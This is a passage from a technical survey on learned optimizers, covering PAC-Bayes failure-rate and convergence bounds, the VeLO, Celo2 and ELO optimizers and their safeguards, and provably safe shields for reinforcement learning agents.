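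The shares don't have to be equal. If a candidate receives a share π of δ before anyone sees the data, its bound has an extra log(1/π) in the numerator, so larger shares can tighten the bounds for promising candidates but loosen the others. This doesn't work directly for a neural network, whose weights can take infinitely many values. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea in four steps.

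1. Before seeing the sample, the designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over the optimizer's weights, called the prior.
2. Training uses the sample to choose another distribution P, called the posterior. As *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) points out, it can be any distribution that depends on the data and need not come from Bayes' rule.
3. The program computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀), which is the average, over weights drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's density divided by P₀'s. It is zero when the two distributions are equal.
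4. A theorem bounds the true failure rate using the observed failure rate and the divergence.

For one weight with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is 0.5 if only the mean changes, to 1, and 4.5 if it changes to 3. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 without moving the mean gives a divergence of about 1.8. When the weights are independent, their divergences add up. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely candidates gives a divergence of log 1,000, which is exactly what dividing δ equally among them adds to log(1/δ).

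The version that Sambharya and Stellato use is due to Maurer. For N ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior P satisfies

kl(R̂(P)‖R(P)) ≤ [KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)]/N

where R̂(P) is the failure rate on the sample, averaged over weights drawn from P, and R(P) is the same average for new problems. With 50,000 problems, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a divergence of 500, the right-hand side is about 0.01. An observed failure rate of 5% then gives a bound of 8.8%.

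The proof begins with a fixed set of weights, for which the average of exp(N·kl) over random samples is at most 2√N. Averaging over the prior doesn't change this limit, because the prior doesn't depend on the sample. This step would fail if the designer chose the prior after seeing the sample. By Markov's inequality, the prior average exceeds 2√N/δ with probability at most δ. Switching from the prior to any posterior then adds at most the divergence between the two.

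The result covers the average over random draws of the optimizer's weights, and a single draw may be worse than that average. Other PAC-Bayes bounds cover a single draw, and *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses one for controllers.

### Training on the bound

Because the theorem holds for every posterior at once, training can search for the posterior with the best bound. Sambharya and Stellato use normal distributions with independent weights for both prior and posterior. Training sets the mean and variance of each weight in the posterior. It also chooses one prior variance for each group of weights from a fixed grid, and the bound includes a small extra term to account for that choice.

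In each training step, the program draws weights from the current posterior, runs the optimizer, and differentiates the resulting bound. A failure count has no useful gradient, so the program replaces it with a smooth function of the loss. It computes the bound by solving a one-dimensional problem with bisection, then differentiates the solution implicitly.

Minimizing the bound alone often gave poor results, because training pushed the weights towards the prior mean, typically zero, and so reduced the divergence to almost nothing. Sambharya and Stellato therefore add a penalty that keeps the right-hand side of the inequality near a target value. They try six targets between 0.01 and 0.3 and reduce the stated confidence accordingly.

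After training, the program draws up to 20,000 sets of weights from the posterior, runs each on the training problems and counts the actual failures. It then computes the final bound from that count, allowing for the finite number of draws. The smooth substitute affects only how good the posterior is, so it doesn't invalidate the bound.

### How tight the bounds were for learned optimizers

Sambharya and Stellato used 50,000 training problems and 1,000 test problems in each experiment. The first experiment was sparse recovery with a 256 × 512 matrix and ten steps. The table gives the squared error relative to the signal in decibels, where 0 means the error is as large as the signal and each drop of 10 means the squared error is ten times smaller. GLISTA extends ALISTA with learned gates that adjust the size of each entry and step.

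| Method | Trained parameters | Error on the better half of problems, observed | Bound | Error on the best 90%, observed | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTA | 0 | −0.39 | – | −0.09 | – |
| LISTA | 3,932,170 | −1.57 | −1 | −1.04 | 0 |
| TiLISTA | 131,092 | −33.05 | −31 | −28.58 | −22 |
| ALISTA | 20 | −35.06 | −33 | −29.82 | −27 |
| GLISTA | 50 | −41.78 | −41 | −39.19 | −38 |

Each figure is the largest error among the stated share of problems. The guaranteed errors of the last three methods are far below the errors that ISTA actually reaches.

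When trained on the bound, LISTA barely improves on ISTA, although ordinary training makes it one of the fast methods. LISTA has 3.9 million weights. If each added only 0.1 to the divergence, the right-hand side of the inequality would be 7.9, and the bound would allow a failure rate above 99.9%. Training on the bound avoids this by keeping the weights so close to the prior that LISTA learns very little.

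The quality of the prior matters as much as the size of the network. TiLISTA has 131,092 weights, but its prior is centred on the matrix that ALISTA computes from A alone, which is already close to a good answer. Häusner and colleagues face the same problem with their sequence of networks. In their bound, they add random noise to the change in weights from each network to the next, so that the divergence depends on how far the weights drift. Starting each network from the weights of the previous one keeps the drift small, though not small enough for a useful bound.

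The second experiment tested a learned starting point for gradient descent on a quadratic function of 20 variables. Gradient descent from zero reached a residual of 0.01 within 304 steps on 90% of the problems. From the learned starting point, it needed only one step, while the bound guaranteed that 158 would be enough. For 80% of the problems, the bound was 31 steps.

In the third, a small neural network had to fit a sine curve from five data points, starting from learned initial weights (a method called model-agnostic meta-learning). After ten steps, the bound guarantees that the fitted curve stays within 1 of the true one everywhere on 81% of new curves. A network pretrained in the ordinary way managed this on about 33%. The bound on the failure rate never fell below 5%, so it gives no guarantee for 95% of the curves. (The published table appears to swap its two measures of error, since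 it lists mean squared errors larger than the square of the largest error.)

### Turning a convergence proof into a probability

These bounds concern a fixed number of steps. Convergence is harder to handle statistically because it can't be observed in a finite run. In *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize* (ICML 2025), Sucker and Ochs (2024) therefore look for properties that a program can observe and that together imply convergence. The probability of convergence is then at least the probability that all these properties hold.

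They take the properties from a 2013 theorem by Attouch and colleagues, which covers functions that are neither smooth nor convex. The points z₀, z₁, … of a run on the loss f must satisfy three conditions.

1. *Sufficient decrease*: for some a > 0, f(zₜ₊₁) + a‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖² ≤ f(zₜ) at every step.
2. *Relative error*: for some b > 0, there is a subgradient v of f at each new point with ‖v‖ ≤ b‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖.
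3. *Boundedness*: the points stay within some finite distance of the origin.

The loss must also be bounded below, be continuous wherever it is finite, and satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality, which generalizes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality and holds for most functions used in practice. The run then converges to a critical point, where zero is a subgradient.

Summing the first condition over all iterations shows that the squared step lengths have a finite sum, so the steps shrink to zero. By the second condition, the subgradients do too. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality prevents the points from drifting endlessly along a flat valley.

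Sucker and Ochs give examples of what happens when a condition fails. On f(u, v) = ½(u² + v²), a rule that shrinks u by 10% per step and never changes v satisfies the first and third conditions, but it converges to (0, v) instead of the minimum. On f(z) = e^(−z), steps of length 1/t satisfy the first condition, but z grows without limit.

A safeguard would enforce such conditions at every step. Sucker and Ochs leave the update unrestricted and estimate how often the conditions hold. Their theorem uses a PAC-Bayes bound due to Catoni. With probability at least 1 − ε over N training problems, every posterior ρ satisfies

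P(the run converges) ≥ 1 − Φ( v̂ + [KL(ρ‖prior) + log(1/ε)]/λ )

where v̂ is the share of training runs that violate at least one condition, averaged over ρ, and Φ(p) = (1 − e^(−λp/N))/(1 − e^(−λ/N)). The designer fixes the positive number λ in advance. When λ is small compared with N, Φ(p) is close to p. For example, if 10% of 250 runs violate a condition, the posterior equals the prior, ε = 0.01 and λ = 150, the theorem guarantees convergence on at least 83% of new problems. (A simplified version in the paper has a plus sign before the divergence term, which should be a minus.)

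The theorem builds on *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (2024), in which Sucker and Ochs treat a whole run as one random object, so that any measurable property of the run can generalize. Their 2023 paper covered only gradient steps with learned settings. According to Sambharya and Stellato, it also assumed limits on the loss that are hard to verify.

### What the experiments checked

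Ordinary training produced a fast optimizer that often violated the first condition, so the bound would have been useless. Sucker and Ochs continued training and tested the optimizer every 1,000 iterations. They kept the new weights only if the share of problems that satisfied the conditions had risen, and stopped when it reached about 90%. They report that this stage is difficult, slow and not certain to work. The method doesn't restrict the optimizer's design, but the optimizer has to learn in training much of what a safeguard would enforce.

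They then built a prior over a finite set of weight settings near the trained one, computed the best posterior, and used its most probable setting. These stages used three independent sets of problems, two of 500 and one of 250.

| | Quadratic functions | Training a small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 200 variables, varying curvature | 351 weights, ReLU units, fitting a polynomial to 50 noisy points |
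| Steps used in training | 500 | 250 |
| Baseline | heavy-ball momentum with the best worst-case settings | Adam, best of 100 step sizes |
| Result | learned optimizer clearly faster | learned optimizer lowers the loss faster |
| Guaranteed share of convergent runs | about 75% | about 92% |

On the quadratics, the bound was close to the observed share of runs that satisfied the conditions. The share that converged was clearly higher, because a run can converge even if its loss rises for a few steps.

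The percentages don't quite guarantee convergence, because the program checked the conditions only over finite runs. Sucker and Ochs acknowledge this and argue that enough steps bring the optimizer sufficiently close to a critical point. But the conditions require only that *some* a and b exist. Suitable values always exist for a finite run whose loss falls at every step, so the check only tests whether the loss kept falling. The rule that never changes v would pass after any number of steps. Fixing a and b in advance would make the check stricter, since a rule that stops in the wrong place would eventually violate the second condition.

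For the neural network, Sucker and Ochs also plot the distance to a critical point. They estimate that point by running 50,000 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 10⁻⁶ from the end of each run. These steps can move the weights by at most 0.05 times the largest gradient norm along the way, so the estimate must lie near where the run ended. The plot is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

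Sucker and Ochs add that the first condition is poorly suited to mini-batch training, because the loss does not fall at every noisy step. They leave an extension to mini-batch training for future work.

### When the problems change

All of these guarantees assume that new problems come from the same distribution as the sample. Sucker and Ochs call this the main drawback of such bounds. If the optimizer always fails on a tenth of next month's problems, its failure rate is at least 10%, even if it succeeded on 1,000 earlier problems. The earlier bound still holds, but only for the original distribution. ALISTA failed in this way when it diverged on unfamiliar signals.

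If the probability of every event differs by at most d between the old and new problem distributions, the failure rate rises by at most d. But users rarely know d, and for continuous data even a small change in scale can make d nearly 1.

The samples must also be independent. Sambharya and Stellato note that this is often untrue in control, where each problem depends on the solution to the previous one. A thousand consecutive problems from one drone flight may contain little more information than a few independent ones. An engineer can instead treat each flight as one sample and count failed flights, but she then needs 1,000 independent flights for the same bound.

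If the distribution of problems changes, one response is to repeat the count on a new sample, which requires no retraining if the optimizer is fixed. This helps only if someone notices the change, and the new bound becomes available after the optimizer has run on problems from the new distribution.

Another approach is to combine the statistical bound with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the distribution. Martin and colleagues do this for algorithms that converge by construction. Their corrected algorithm cannot diverge, so its cost has an upper limit, and a PAC-Bayes bound on its average cost follows when the correction is random. If the problems change but stay within the class that the convergence theorem covers, the bound on average cost no longer holds, but the algorithm still converges. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* takes the same approach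 to controllers, using a prior and a posterior that assign probability only to stable controllers.

Ranjan and colleagues' robust training allows for limited shifts in the problem distribution, but without a practical guarantee. Sucker and Ochs also point to work on the design of the update itself, such as Math-L2O. This may make an optimizer less sensitive to a shift, but it does not bound the failure rate after one.

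## VeLO, Celo2 and ELO: large learned optimizers without a proof

Probability bounds require running an optimizer on hundreds or thousands of sample problems, which is impractical when each problem is training a language model. The worst-case theorems do not cover the loss in this setting either. The evidence for learned optimizers in real neural-network training is therefore only experimental. Their designers have still built fixed components around the trained network, and some of these act as safeguards, though without a proof.

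### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to make their learned optimizer, VeLO, general by meta-training it on a very wide range of tasks. For each weight tensor, such as the weight matrix of one layer, an LSTM with 512 units takes as input summary statistics of the weights and gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units, which computes the update for every weight in the tensor. The LSTM takes more compute to run than the tiny network, but it runs only once per tensor.

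Metz and colleagues meta-trained VeLO with evolution strategies. This method adds random noise to the optimizer's parameters, trains a model to completion with each noisy copy, and moves the parameters towards the noise that gave a lower final loss. It never differentiates through the training run, so it avoids the usual problems with long unrolls. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

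VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small benchmark tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them. An independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), found no consistent advantage in loss or speed on MLCommons, a standard set of larger training tasks. It also found that VeLO is sensitive to the planned number of steps, which the user has to supply, so VeLO still needs some tuning.

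Metz and colleagues report these failures themselves, all on tasks unlike those in meta-training.

| Task | What happened |
|---|---|
| Language model, 100 million weights | many runs diverged until weight decay, a small pull of every weight towards zero, stopped the activations from growing |
| Language model, 8 billion weights | unstable even with weight decay, and behind an untuned hand-designed optimizer |
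| Vision model, 650 million weights | behind a heavily tuned Adam |
| Graph network, 200,000 steps or more | worse than in shorter runs |
| Continuing a finished run past its planned end | slow divergence, or a spike in the loss if VeLO's memory is reset |
| Simulated four-legged robot, reinforcement learning | lower reward than Adam, and in one setup the robot only learned to stand still |

When VeLO took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss spiked immediately. If a guard switched between VeLO and a fallback such as Adam, every return to VeLO would start with a spike. The guard would reject VeLO each time, and the run would become an Adam run with extra computation. VeLO may also let the loss level off or rise in the middle of a run, then cut it sharply just before the planned end, because Metz and colleagues meta-trained it only on the final loss. A guard that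 compares losses halfway through could discard a run that was going to finish ahead.

### Celo2 fixes the length of the step

*Celo* (2025), by Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, but it learned the step-size schedule along with the update rule and failed on large tasks. *Celo2* (February 2026), by Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, trains only the direction of the update and leaves the step size to the user.

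1. For every weight, the program updates three running averages of the gradient over different time spans and one of the squared gradient, plus row and column statistics.
2. A network with two hidden layers of eight units turns these quantities, after normalization, into one number per weight.
3. The program orthogonalizes the resulting matrix, which makes its singular values roughly equal, so that no single direction dominates the update. This operation comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer.
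4. It divides the matrix by its root mean square (RMS), so that the average squared entry is exactly 1.
5. It multiplies by the learning rate η, which follows a fixed schedule, and subtracts the result from the weights, with some weight decay.

In the language-model runs, Adam updates the embeddings, which turn words into vectors, and one-dimensional parameters such as biases.

Meta-training used four image-classification tasks with images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. The runs lasted 100 to 2,000 steps, and meta-training updated the optimizer every 50 steps using persistent evolution strategies. This method carries the accumulated noise from one segment of a run to the next, so that short segments don't bias the result. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours. VeLO's meta-training took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, though on different chips.

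The largest test of Celo2 was training a GPT-3-type language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than the networks in meta-training. It stayed stable and outperformed both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay. On an image task of 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in meta-training, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. Celo2 also matched AdamW on three Atari games where VeLO stalled.

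The comparison with Muon is much closer. On a 124-million-weight model, Muon ended with a validation loss of 3.35636, the standard Celo2 with 3.36785, and a variant with smaller steps with 3.35588. The gap between Muon and the variant is too small to mean anything without repeated runs. The variant differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the learned network's output instead of the momentum. On this task, the learned part did about as well as a running average of gradients, and the hand-designed parts of the optimizer may account for most of the performance.

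### What normalization does and doesn't limit

Dividing by the RMS gives every update to a tensor with n weights a length of η√n, whatever the network outputs. In the 50,000-step image run, the learning rate η peaked at 0.000046 and decayed to zero, so the rates add up to about 1.15. Apart from weight decay, which only pulls weights towards zero, no hidden weight matrix could have moved by more than 1.15 in RMS. This limits the kind of growth that made VeLO diverge on the 100-million-weight model, but it guarantees only that the weights stay bounded over a finite run.

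Normalization does not make the method converge. If the loss is ½x² and every step has length 0.3, a run starting at 1 goes to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, then alternates between −0.2 and 0.1 forever. Only decaying the learning rate can stop this. Normalization also does not control the direction, so if the network's output points uphill, the optimizer takes a full-length step uphill.

Moudgil and colleagues used a simpler version of Celo2, without orthogonalization or Adam, to train a language model with 30 million weights, removing or changing parts of the recipe one at a time.

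| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 3.812 |
| Network also learns the size of each update | 3.900 |
| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| Normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Clipping of long updates instead of normalization | 4.084 |
| No random rescaling of the weights in meta-training | 4.417 |

Clipping is the closest of these to a conventional safeguard, since it acts only when an update is too long, but it did worse than no limit. Adding normalization after meta-training didn't help either. The network apparently has to learn under the restriction, which suggests that training with the limit in place, as Martin and colleagues do, is better than adding a safeguard later.

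The table shows final loss but not how easily each version diverges. Moudgil and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for every row and kept the best result. The main results also come from a search over seven learning rates, which acts as a crude safeguard because it discards whole runs that go badly. At the highest rate, Celo2 did worse on the language model and became unstable on the Atari game for which they report a detailed sweep. Normalization therefore makes a good learning rate easier to find but doesn't protect against a bad one.

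### ELO trains under a temporary expert

Celo2's meta-training runs stop at 2,000 steps, while a language-model run of the sizes above takes nearly 20,000. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, address this gap with a meta-training method, ELO. They point out that restarting every run from random weights uses most of the computation on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. ELO therefore saves the state with the lowest loss from each run and starts 80% of new runs from a saved state. In their tests, raising this share from 10% to 90% increased the latest step reached in meta-training from 5,153 to 91,221.

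Late steps are also where an untrained optimizer diverges, so ELO adds supervision by a hand-designed optimizer, the expert. At each step of a meta-training run, both optimizers propose new weights, and the program moves to a weighted average:

θₙ₊₁ = (1 − α) θ_expert + α θ_learned

Over meta-training, α rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the objective shifts in the same way from imitating the expert to lowering the task loss. The imitation part of the objective combines the angle between the two updates, weighted 0.7, with the difference in their lengths, weighted 0.3.

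Early in meta-training, the average acts like a soft fallback because it keeps the run close to a method known to work. By the end of meta-training, the expert has no influence, and the finished optimizer runs without one. Supervision thus affects what the network learns but does not limit its updates after meta-training.

An experiment on a simple learned optimizer with no output normalization suggests that the expert stabilizes meta-training. With saved states but no expert, meta-training was unstable and the resulting optimizer did badly on a language model. With the expert alone, meta-training was stable and results on the language model were considerably better. Using both gave the best results. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

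| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| Simple network, ordinary meta-training | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| Simple network, ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |
| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2 meta-trained with ELO | 76.11 | 76.42 |

Without normalization, the simple network nearly fails on the vision transformer, while Celo2 does well. ELO brings the simple network almost to Celo2's level without changing its formula. Supervision during meta-training can apparently achieve much the same result as a restriction built into the update, at least on these tasks.

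On language models with 30 and 124 million weights, the ELO version of Celo2 had the lowest validation loss, ahead of Muon, the expert it learned from. On the 1.3-billion-weight model, which Huang and colleagues trained on about 10 billion tokens, Muon was best, but the ELO version still clearly beat the original Celo2 and beat AdamW. The largest model is the fairest test, because they had used the 30-million model to choose the expert and the 124-million model to choose how often to resume from saved states. They acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

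*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) restricts the direction of the update instead. For each group of at most 256 weights, the update is a weighted average of stored past gradients, multiplied by a learned gain. The update can't point in a direction unrelated to the recent gradients, but the formula doesn't tie the gain to the curvature, so it still allows gradient descent with a step large enough to diverge.

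After meta-training on 160-step runs, this optimizer trained a small BERT language model for 100,000 steps and reached a validation loss of 3.463, against 3.810 for Adam. On a small GPT model the losses were much closer, at 4.250 for the learned optimizer and 4.268 for Adam. Adam had its default settings in both comparisons and also updated the embedding and output layers in the learned runs. The results are better evidence that the optimizer is stable over long runs than that it outperforms a tuned Adam.

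### What a proof would still need

Celo2's fixed step length supplies part of a convergence argument. Suppose the loss f is L-smooth, every step has length s, and the cosine of the angle between the step and the negative gradient is always at least c > 0. The smoothness inequality then gives

f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − cs‖∇f(xₜ)‖ + Ls²/2

Adding this up over T steps shows that the average gradient norm is at most

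(f(x₀) − f_inf)/(csT) + Ls/(2c)

where f_inf is a lower bound on the loss. If s is proportional to 1/√T, the bound falls like 1/√T, as for gradient descent. Checking the angle requires one inner product and no second gradient. Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki enforce a condition of this type in their conjugate gradient methods. Nothing in Celo2 enforces it, and the other assumptions fail in neural-network training.

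Since the loss is not convex, even a proof would guarantee only an approximate stationary point. The constant L can also fail to exist, even in networks without ReLU units. With two weights, u and v, and the loss (uv − 1)², for example, the curvature along u is 2v², which grows without limit as v grows.

Measuring L locally at the start of a run doesn't solve this. *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* (2026) estimates curvature by shrinking a trial step until the loss falls by enough. The accepted step dropped from 0.0625 to 0.0039, the smallest value the procedure could return, within about five optimizer steps. If the accepted step tracks 1/L, a step size fixed at the initial 1/L would soon be at least eight times the 2/L limit for gradient descent.

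Noise weakens any check based on a mini-batch, including the loss guard. A step's angle to a mini-batch gradient may differ greatly from its angle to the true gradient. *Safeguarded Accelerated Adaptive Search under Unreliable Gradient Oracles* (2026) tests a method that accepts or rejects steps on a small digit-recognition task in which some gradients point the wrong way. A version that shortened its trial steps late in training reached a lower loss but accepted reversed gradients more often. This is probably because a short step changes the loss very little in either direction, which makes good and bad steps harder to tell apart.

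A guard also adds computation and memory. Celo2 already takes about 1.3 times as long as Adam. If a guard doubled the computation per step, the learned optimizer would have to finish in fewer than half as many steps as a hand-designed one to match its total computation, and Celo2 has shown no such lead over Muon. Celo2 stores the weights and four running averages for each weight. For 1.3 billion weights in 32-bit numbers, that is about 26 gigabytes, and a guard that can undo a step has to store a second copy.

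### No guard test at this size

No known test from 2025 or 2026 evaluates a safeguard on VeLO, Celo2, an ELO-trained optimizer or any other learned optimizer of this class. The closest experiments add safeguards to other methods.

- Or put the rollback controller on AdamW and did not attempt a convergence proof, on the grounds that such guarantees are generally unattainable for modern deep learning.
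- Swapnil and colleagues come closest in model size, but PrePO's guard protects a fixed formula.
- *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking* uses its curvature estimate to limit Adam's learning rate. With the rate set 100 times too high, plain Adam diverged on seven of nine network architectures, and the guarded version trained on all nine.

Even methods with a convergence theorem may include steps that the theorem doesn't cover. For example, Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki include an optional emergency step for when their verified fallback fails, and their convergence guarantee excludes that step.

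A first experiment that needs little compute could be to run Celo2 with a safeguard at a learning rate of 0.001. In its learning-rate sweep on the 30-million-weight language model, Celo2 did worse at this rate than at 0.000464. The guarded run would show whether a safeguard can recover the lost performance without tuning the rate, and whether the gain is worth the extra computation.

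## Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning agents that keep learning

A program can undo a bad optimizer step by restoring the old weights, but nobody can undo a collision caused by a reinforcement learning agent, so a safety check has to come before the agent acts. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. By trial and error, it improves its policy, the rule that picks its actions. In a constrained decision problem, actions also have costs, and the agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Meta reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience, much as meta-training prepares an optimizer for new functions.

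Researchers call an agent safe either when it almost never enters a forbidden state or when its average cost stays below a set limit.

### A proved condition with unknown quantities

A shield checks each action that an agent proposes and replaces any action that it cannot prove safe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that become less strict as the agent measures its surroundings. The main example is a train that must stop before point e on the track and chooses its acceleration once per control cycle of at most T seconds.

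Suppose the train can accelerate at rate A and brake at rate B, both known exactly. From speed v it needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. At position x, the shield allows acceleration only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The left side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for a whole cycle and then braked as hard as possible. If the condition holds, the train can still stop in time by braking at the end of the cycle; otherwise the shield brakes now. A train that starts with enough room to stop therefore never passes e, whichever permitted actions the agent chooses.

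The train may not respond exactly as commanded, so Feng and colleagues model its true acceleration as θu + φ, where u is the commanded value and θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps upper and lower bounds on θ and an upper bound on φ, and uses the worst values they allow. For a train moving at 20 m/s with a commanded braking rate of 1 m/s², the table gives the distance to e that the shield would require before allowing a command of 0.5 m/s² for one second.

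| What the shield knows | Guaranteed braking rate (m/s²) | Distance required |
|---|---|---|
| θ between 0.7 and 1.3, φ at most 0.2 | 0.50 | 455 m |
| θ between 0.9 and 1.1, φ at most 0.05 | 0.85 | 270 m |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0 exactly | 1.00 | 230 m |

An expert proves the condition once, before the agent runs, with the bounds left as symbols. The proof must show that a permitted action always leads to another state from which the train can stop, and that at least one permitted action always exists. Tighter bounds must also never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Feng and colleagues' four case studies required 32 such proofs in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software and physical motion. It completed 27 automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user can complete each of the others in under an hour.

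### Measurements and the safety budget

The bounds tighten through noisy measurements. In another version of the example, the slope of the track adds an unknown acceleration f(x), which changes by at most k per metre. A measurement ωᵢ taken at position xᵢ has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The average of n measurements gives an upper bound on f(x) that is wrong with probability at most ε:

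average of (ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σz/√n

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. With σ = 0.1 m/s², the noise margin is 0.56 for a single measurement and 0.11 for 25 measurements. Adding distant measurements reduces the noise margin but increases the term with k, so the best number of measurements depends on the track and the sensor.

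The agent can learn how many measurements to combine and how large an ε to accept. These choices cannot invalidate the bound, because the agent makes them without seeing the measured values. If it could compute ten bounds and keep the most favourable one, the chance of an error would be about ten times as large. The shield also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, since the train's position by then may depend on the measured value.

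Each statistical update produces a wrong bound with probability at most ε, and the shield subtracts ε from a safety budget. The probability that any bound is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities, so a budget of 10⁻⁶ allows a hundred updates at ε = 10⁻⁸. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stop improving, but the shield keeps working with the last ones.

The theorem in Feng and colleagues guarantees that, if the agent starts in a safe state, every state it reaches is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget. The proof covers every sequence of permitted actions, so the guarantee holds however the agent chooses among them, even if it is untrained or changes its own learning rule halfway through a run. Safe-L2O's theorem likewise makes no assumption about the learned rule.

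In this design, the test is the proved condition and the fallback is full braking. The problem class consists of environments that behave as the model describes for some values of the unknowns and whose sensor errors follow the stated distribution. If a real track changes slope faster than k allows, the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent makes any progress on its task, since a train that always brakes is safe.

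### Budgets over many episodes

Feng and colleagues also train agents across a family of environments. Each episode may have a different track, so the shield resets its bounds and receives a new failure-probability budget. These budgets add up across episodes. With a budget of 0.001 per episode, the probability of at least one failure is at most 0.1 over 100 episodes, but over 1,000 episodes the bound reaches 1 and gives no information. If each episode failed independently with probability 0.001, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 episodes would be about 63%.

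The experiments used a budget of 10⁻⁷ per episode and 400,000 training steps. Even if every episode had lasted only one step, the bound on the whole training run would have been 0.04. With 40-step episodes, it would be 0.001. But under any fixed budget per episode, the bound eventually reaches 1 and becomes uninformative, which happens here after ten million episodes.

A designer could instead reduce the budget over time, for example to 0.001/n² for episode n. The total then stays below 0.0017 however many episodes follow. The thousandth episode would have a budget of 10⁻⁹, which raises z from 3.1 to 6.0, so the shield would need about four times as many measurements for the same noise margin. That increase is modest, but the calculation assumes that the sensor's errors follow the normal curve far into the tails, where a few thousand test readings provide almost no evidence.

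### What the shielded agents learned

The next table compares an agent without a shield, one whose shield never updates its bounds, and one with the full method. Each number is an average over three training runs.

| Task | Reward without shield | Crashes in training without shield | Reward with fixed shield | Reward with adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one fixed hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
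| Train on new tracks, irregular slopes and accurate sensor | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on new tracks, smooth slopes and noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No agent with either shield crashed during or after training. Three of the unshielded agents did well on reward but still crashed occasionally after training, and the aircraft agent crashed 25 times in 10,000 test steps. The evidence for a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁷ comes from the proof, which depends on its assumptions, and not from these tests, because even 10,000 episodes without a crash only rule out rates above about 0.03%.

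The bridge task shows how an agent can learn to work with its shield. The robot doesn't know where the bridge is, and the shield stops it from stepping onto ground that might be river. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp, and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. With the fixed shield, it never learned to cross. In the aircraft task, the agent treats the intruder as hostile until measurements show that the intruder is following the standard avoidance rules, and then makes a gentler manoeuvre.

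The shield took between 2% and 15% of the training time. Most of the effort goes into writing and proving the model, which is possible for a train but hard for an environment that nobody can describe in equations.

### Starting from a safe policy on a new task

*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) requires no equations for the new task, but it uses the weaker sense of safety. A policy is safe if the expected discounted sum of its constraint values, which lie between −1 and 1 at each step, is at least zero. Discounting multiplies the value at step t by γᵗ, with γ below 1, so later steps count less.

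Training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm.

1. The program samples tasks from a distribution and keeps a smaller set, chosen so that almost any new task lies within a distance ε of a kept one. The distance is the largest difference between two tasks in their rewards, constraint values, starting states or transition probabilities.
2. It computes a near-optimal policy for each kept task. These are the candidates.
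3. It computes one further policy that is safe on all the kept tasks, with a margin of at least ξ.

The agent then faces an unknown task from the same distribution, in the real world.

1. The program picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward.
2. At the start of each episode it runs this candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise. At first α is 0.
3. It compares the average reward and constraint value of these episodes with the predictions from training. If either differs by more than the allowed error, it discards the candidate, resets α to 0 and moves on to the next.
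4. If the predictions hold up for enough episodes, it raises α and repeats the comparison.

The safeguard uses the comparison with predictions as its test and the safe policy as its fallback. The problem class consists of tasks from the training distribution, with the extra assumption that one policy is safe on all of them by the margin ξ. Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks from a different distribution to future work.

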